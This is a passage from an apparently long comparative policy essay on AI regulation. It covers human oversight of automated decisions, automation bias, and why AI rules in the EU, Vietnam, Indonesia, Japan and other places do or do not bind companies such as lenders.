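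The number of systems that needed an assessment and went without one is therefore unknown. The refugee board had done no assessments by December 2023, according to IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), an official answer from the immigration department. The board also bought no AI services, according to the same answer, so it may have had nothing to assess. The immigration department reported a perfect score for its own compliance in a government management review.

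Das and colleagues argue that the register describes the technology but leaves out the staff who run it, including their training and discretion. They conclude that it offers "visibility without contestability". They studied the register's entries and did not watch officials at work, so human oversight in Canadian offices could be better or worse than the entries suggest.

Canada has shown that a government can impose fairly detailed duties on itself without a new AI statute. But its record is a poor guide to how banks would react to the EU's rules, because government departments, unlike banks, do not face large fines or lose customers.

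### Do human overseers catch mistakes?

Even full compliance with an oversight duty protects people only if the overseers notice and correct errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that the evidence was against overseers doing so. Twenty of the documents restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

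Green objects to the first group because the word "solely" leaves a loophole in the GDPR. A right to human review after a decision also puts the burden on the person harmed, who may not know about the right or may get a remedy too late.

The second group runs into automation bias. In experiments going back to the 1990s, people missed problems that the machine did not flag and followed its advice even when other evidence showed it was wrong. Similarly, in later field evidence, London police using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were.

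Human reviewers can also do harm when they override an algorithm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In lending, overrides could add errors. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 automated loan refusals are wrong. If a loan officer reverses 30 refusals, but only ten of those were wrong, the officer corrects ten errors and adds 20, which leaves the bank with 60.

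None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful" oversight. Green found that they generally called for overseers who could overrule the system, understood it and considered other evidence. Green doubted that these conditions would be enough, and proposed that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Canada's directive requires a written assessment but no proof that overseers catch errors.

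Green's review is five years old, and newer evidence is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to work fast. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that suited their field. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts on realistic tasks.

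Effort also seems to affect whether people correct an AI system's mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A bank creates the same problem if it makes loan officers write a page of reasons whenever they reverse the system's recommendation, but nothing when they accept it.

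Skill may not fully protect people from the influence of recommendations. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants who received no recommendation required fairly strong evidence before saying yes, while those who saw recommendations required less. More expert participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their standard of evidence shifted just as much. The participants were lay people, however, so the result may not apply to experienced loan officers.

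### Training, time and authority

The best reply to Green is that most of the failures come from bad working conditions, which an employer can change. Green's own review offers some support for this. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had full discretion over which reports to investigate, overrode many of their system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests giving users accurate expectations of a system and making them think slowly. Explanations may also help. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a benefit from them in an experiment on parole decisions.

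I find this reply persuasive as far as it goes, but an employer still has to show that its overseers are effective. Counting how often they agree with the system is not enough, because agreeing with a correct score is not a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) has a more useful design. Participants, some from the US Military Academy and some from the general public, identified aircraft before and after receiving advice, and the researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. A bank supervisor could similarly slip some wrong scores into a loan officer's queue and count how many the officer caught.

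Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers to have competence and authority. This covers much of what is requested in the reply, but the article does not limit overseers' caseload. An employee who works 1,700 hours a year and is responsible for 40,000 credit decisions in that time has about two and a half minutes for each.

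## Why some documents bind and others do not

The number of minutes a loan officer has for each decision matters only where a law requires someone to oversee the system. The table below compares the main AI text in each case on the seven questions, as of December 2026. The rows for the EU, South Korea and Vietnam describe the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

| Text | Legal force? | Who is addressed? | A specific act? | Does it apply yet? | Who verifies? | Which authority can act? | Penalty or remedy? |
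|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | None | Governments, AI actors | No | As an expectation | A committee of governments | None | None |
| EU: AI Act | Yes | Providers, deployers | Yes | No; from December 2027 | Mostly the provider, then authorities | National authorities | Fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act | Yes | Mainly the government | Only cooperation | Yes | The government, if companies cooperate | The government, by advice only | None |
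| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes | AI developers and service companies | Yes | Yes | The ministry, with most investigations paused | The ministry | Small fines, mostly suspended |
| ASEAN guide | None | Developers, deployers | Many, as advice | As advice | The company | None | None |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | None | Financial institutions | Many, as expectations | No; from October 2027 | The institution, then MAS | MAS | Possible orders; no fine for ignoring them |
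| Malaysia: AI Governance Bill | None | Developers, deployers | Planned | No | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Thailand: 2025 draft | None | Providers, deployers | Planned | No | Sector regulators | Sector regulators | Orders to stop; fines not settled |
| Philippines: Senate Bill 25 | None | Those who develop or use AI | Planned | No | A proposed commission | A proposed commission | Planned |
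| Vietnam: AI Law | Yes | Providers, deployers | Yes | No; from early 2027 | The provider or an outside body, then inspectors | The science ministry | Suspension, compensation; no clear fines |
| Indonesia: ethics draft | None | Ministries, companies, users | Some | No | The company, then ministries | Ministries, by mediation | None |

Seven of the eleven texts have no legal force. Japan's statute has legal force but no penalties. Only the EU, South Korea and Vietnam have imposed duties on companies, with penalties for breaching them.

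Few of those sanctions are available as of December 2026. European authorities can fine a company for a prohibited practice such as social scoring, or for hiding that a customer is talking to a machine, but not yet for failing to oversee a high-risk system. South Korea's ministry has suspended fines and investigations except in cases of serious harm. Vietnamese officials can suspend a dangerous system on the high-risk list, but they have no clear fines to impose under the AI Law. So no authority can ordinarily fine a bank under any of these eleven texts for leaving its credit-scoring system unsupervised.

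### What the loan applicant gets

Under all the laws of each place, including those that don't mention AI, the loan applicant's three questions have roughly these answers.

| Where she applies | Can she find out that a machine scored her? | Can she get reasons? | Must a person decide again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she asks |
| South Korea | Yes, if she asks | The main criteria | In some cases |
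| Philippines | Yes, if the system alone decided | In part | Only as official advice |
| Indonesia | No clear right | A reason, perhaps a bare one | She can object; the rest is unclear |
| Singapore | Perhaps, by asking how the bank used her data | No | No |
| Vietnam | From 2027, through a public notice about listed systems | No | No |
| Japan, Malaysia, Thailand | No clear right | No | No |

The two tables don't match, because she does better in the Philippines, which has no AI statute, than in Japan, which has one. Nearly everything she can claim comes from laws on personal data, credit or consumer protection. Vietnam is a partial exception, because its AI Law may entitle her to compensation without proof of fault if the bank's system is on the high-risk list. The reasons AI texts bind therefore explain only part of why people are protected.

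### Who can legislate, and who can inspect

Whether an international body's document binds depends almost entirely on whether that body can legislate. The EU has a legislature, while the OECD and ASEAN do not. Legislative power does not explain the differences between countries, because each has a parliament that can set fines and has done so in other fields.

Enforcement capacity does not decide whether states pass binding AI laws, although a lack of inspectors is a more common explanation for why they hold back. Appaya and Ng do call binding law "extremely resource-intensive to implement", and name this as one of its two main limitations, along with the risk that it goes out of date. But if capacity were decisive, the states with the best inspectors would have legislated first. Singapore probably has the most capable regulators in ASEAN, yet it has no general AI statute. Vietnam's law took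 effect before the portal for notifying systems existed. Indonesia's parliament set large fines to be imposed by a data protection agency that still doesn't exist.

Governments evidently pass laws they cannot yet enforce. The capacity to enforce a law matters more after it passes, when someone has to examine a credit model, for example. In Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026), Heru Sutadi of Indonesia's ICT Institute said the country still had to strengthen its technical standards, AI audits and talent, among other things. Indonesia became the first ASEAN member to complete UNESCO's AI readiness assessment in 2024, so its officials have had two years to study the gaps.

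### Protecting industry, at home and abroad

Every government in the table worries about slowing its own AI industry, so that worry is a poor predictor of which texts bind. Vietnam's leaders are as eager for growth as Japan's, yet the National Assembly still imposed duties. Le and Do's *Vietnam's first standalone AI Law* reports that Vietnamese officials describe AI and semiconductors as twin engines of competitiveness. In the outline of the statute in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), ten of the 35 articles cover infrastructure, national AI sovereignty, innovation and skills, while two cover inspection and violations. Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet set conditions can also get legal protection during trials, according to Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026).

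Indonesia's communications ministry similarly presents its unsigned AI rules as a way to increase productive use of the technology (Antara News, *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology*, 2026).

Concern for industry helps explain what goes into a binding text. South Korea's small fines and grace period, the EU's postponement, and the narrow scope of Japan's planned penalties all reflect it.

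Pressure from foreign companies is a more plausible explanation for Indonesia than for anywhere else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led an AI mission to Southeast Asia that included meetings in Indonesia. Two of its officials, Torres and Llewellyn (2026), then warned against "prescriptive mandates that stifle innovation". But they also called the effort to finish the roadmap regulation timely, because they would rather deal with one framework than with a patchwork of general digital statutes. Such lobbying gives a ministry reasons to soften a text but little reason to leave it unsigned.

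Vietnam counts against this explanation. It depends on foreign trade far more than Indonesia does, yet it passed a binding law. The comparison is imperfect because the foreign manufacturers behind many of Vietnam's exports have less at stake in AI rules than American software companies do.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules often spread to countries that had no part in making them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that has to meet EU rules may build one product to that standard and sell it everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs more. Noer and Putra use the term in this sense. This route depends heavily on the size of the European market, which few large companies can afford to leave. EU rules can also spread when a foreign government copies the EU's law.

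Le and Do call Vietnam's law a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect", citing its risk classes and its emphasis on human-centred, trustworthy AI. They are right that Vietnam borrowed from the EU, but officials must have done most of the borrowing, because companies had not yet had to rebuild their products for Europe. The laws that borrowed from the EU are taking effect before the EU's own high-risk duties.

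A text that borrows from the EU isn't necessarily binding. Indonesia's drafters adapted the EU's risk classes but left out its fines and pre-launch assessment. Vietnam's legislators kept an assessment and added strict liability for deployers, which the EU's AI Act lacks. The EU has influenced how these governments classify AI more than what they do to companies that break the rules.

The size of a country's own market doesn't predict binding law any better. Vietnam has a binding AI law and Indonesia does not, even though Indonesia has the largest economy in Southeast Asia and a large market should give a government leverage over foreign suppliers. South Korea has fines and Japan does not, although Japan's economy is much larger.

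### Vietnam and Indonesia

Vietnam and Indonesia are the closest comparison available. Both belong to ASEAN, rely heavily on foreign AI tools, and borrowed the idea of risk classes from the EU, and both governments say that AI should be human-centred. Indonesia has two unsigned drafts, while Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) describes Vietnam as the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force.

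The difference lies largely in the order in which the two governments acted. Vietnam's National Assembly adopted a set of general AI provisions in mid-2025, and Le and Do report that a separate AI bill followed in under three months. The Assembly passed it that December. The science ministry opened a consultation on the implementing decree on 9 February 2026, and the prime minister signed the decree 80 days later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence including user rights* (2026). The rest of the government had to deal with overlaps with existing rules only after the Assembly had passed the law. VOV reports that ministries and local authorities had to check their rules against it and send the results to the science ministry.

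In Indonesia, ministries have to agree on a regulation before the president signs it, and each has its own jurisdiction to protect. The task force meant to prevent overlapping rules cannot start work until the president signs a regulation that the ministries are still coordinating.

Indonesia cannot quickly get around this through parliament. Putra reports that even the committee that proposed an AI bill left others to judge how urgent it was.

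Vietnam moved quickly, which caused some confusion about which rules applied. Four weeks after the law took effect, Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised that the AI provisions of the earlier digital technology law continued to apply alongside it. Le and Do correctly write that the new law fully replaced those provisions, but a company could easily have followed the other firm's advice.

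Nezar Patria, Indonesia's deputy communications minister, defended the roadmap's five-year period in Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). Under a policy lasting up to ten years, he said, "we might not be able to make changes quickly enough". That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute but a weaker reason to have no statute, because Vietnam put the duties in its law and the list of high-risk systems in a prime minister's decision, which the government can revise without returning to the Assembly. Noer and Putra propose another remedy, a compulsory review of the rules every two or three years.

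How a government divides power therefore explains the gap between these two countries better than capacity, trade or EU influence does. It also fits South Korea, where legislators passed the statute first and left corrections for later. It doesn't fit Japan, where the government could have asked the Diet for penalties in 2025 but chose not to, and is now preparing to ask for them.

The phrase "human-centric" spreads easily because it is vague. A trade ministry can take it to mean useful products and a human rights group can take it to mean protection from discrimination, so both can support the same document. But vagueness doesn't explain why some documents bind and others do not, because the phrase was just as vague in Vietnam as in Indonesia. Vietnam's legislators put people at the centre in Article 4, then wrote Article 14, which sets out what providers and deployers must do. Indonesia's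 drafters required "governance and human control" and left companies to decide what that involves.

### What eleven cases cannot settle

There are nearly as many explanations here as cases, so almost any pattern could be a coincidence. Governments throughout the table had also read the OECD and EU texts before writing their own, so the eleven texts provide less evidence than eleven independent ones would. All eleven come from governments or bodies that favour human-centric language, and a proper test of whether the language matters would need to include countries that regulate AI without it.

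Comparing Vietnam and Indonesia cannot show how much of the difference in speed came from procedure and how much from the political system, because the two countries differ in both. Vietnam is a one-party state, while Indonesia's president governs through a coalition of parties. Officials' stated reasons also may not be their real motives, and President Prabowo has not explained why he hasn't signed.

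The table will date quickly. The president's signature would give Indonesia's ethics draft legal force without penalties, like Japan's statute now. Malaysia could go further if its parliament passes a bill in 2027. Xinhua reports that Malaysia's digital minister plans to coordinate the bill's mechanisms with the health ministry and the ministry for women, family and community development. If these ministries protect their own authority as Indonesia's have, the timetable may slip.

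### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law can point to its speed. Singapore's first AI framework predates every AI statute in the table. Indonesia's communications ministry issued its circular about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and few parliaments, if any, seem to have acted as fast.

Legislators have also drawn on soft law for later statutes, as the EU did with its 2019 checklist for the AI Act and South Korea did with its 2020 guidelines for the AI Basic Act. The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread, so a company selling in several countries will at least find a familiar definition.

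Public buyers can make voluntary principles binding by writing them into contracts. Amsterdam wrote standard terms for the algorithms it buys, on matters such as transparency. The EU's model clauses for public buyers, published in 2023, built on those terms. A supplier that breaks such a clause is in breach of contract whether or not any AI statute applies.

Courts sometimes use soft law. In *Grimaldi* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that national judges must take into account EU recommendations that help them interpret other rules. A recommendation can therefore influence a ruling, but the judge still needs another rule to interpret.

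In most of these examples, soft law works because somebody with binding powers uses it. MAS licenses the bank, the city signs the contract, and the court applies a statute. A loan applicant gains little from a guide that no regulator, buyer or judge has a reason to use. A country also doesn't have to go through a soft-law stage first. Vietnam drew on ideas that others had already tried and enacted its duties before it issued its National AI Ethics Framework.

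### Ethics-washing

Critics suspect that companies and governments often adopt ethical principles to look responsible and so postpone or avoid rules that would constrain them, a practice they call "ethics-washing". Appaya and Ng list it as a risk of industry self-governance, which they consider inappropriate for particularly risky uses in sectors such as finance and healthcare. The warning also applies to the ASEAN guide and Indonesia's ethics draft. Although they come from governments, both rely on self-assessment and would let a bank check its own credit scoring.

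The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the EU's expert group, made the best-known accusation in April 2019, when he publicly called the group's guidelines ethics-washing. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, industry members resisted the term, and the final text used only the phrase "critical concerns".

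Later events support him only in part. The guidelines did not prevent the EU from passing the AI Act, but its ban on social scoring took effect nearly six years after them. It is hard to know whether the guidelines delayed regulation, because the Commission might have needed those years anyway. The Act doesn't cover military uses, so it still lacks the other red line.

Japan provides better evidence that guidance can take the place of law. The outline of the new penalties leaves credit scoring to existing laws and guidelines. The government therefore relies partly on unenforceable guidelines to justify placing no binding AI duty on lenders. This may still be sensible policy if Japan's financial regulator supervises them closely. It also doesn't prove that anyone wrote the guidelines to avoid a binding duty.

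Statutes can also be postponed, as the EU and South Korea have shown. In Japan, some companies have refused to answer officials, and their refusals have become part of the argument for penalties.
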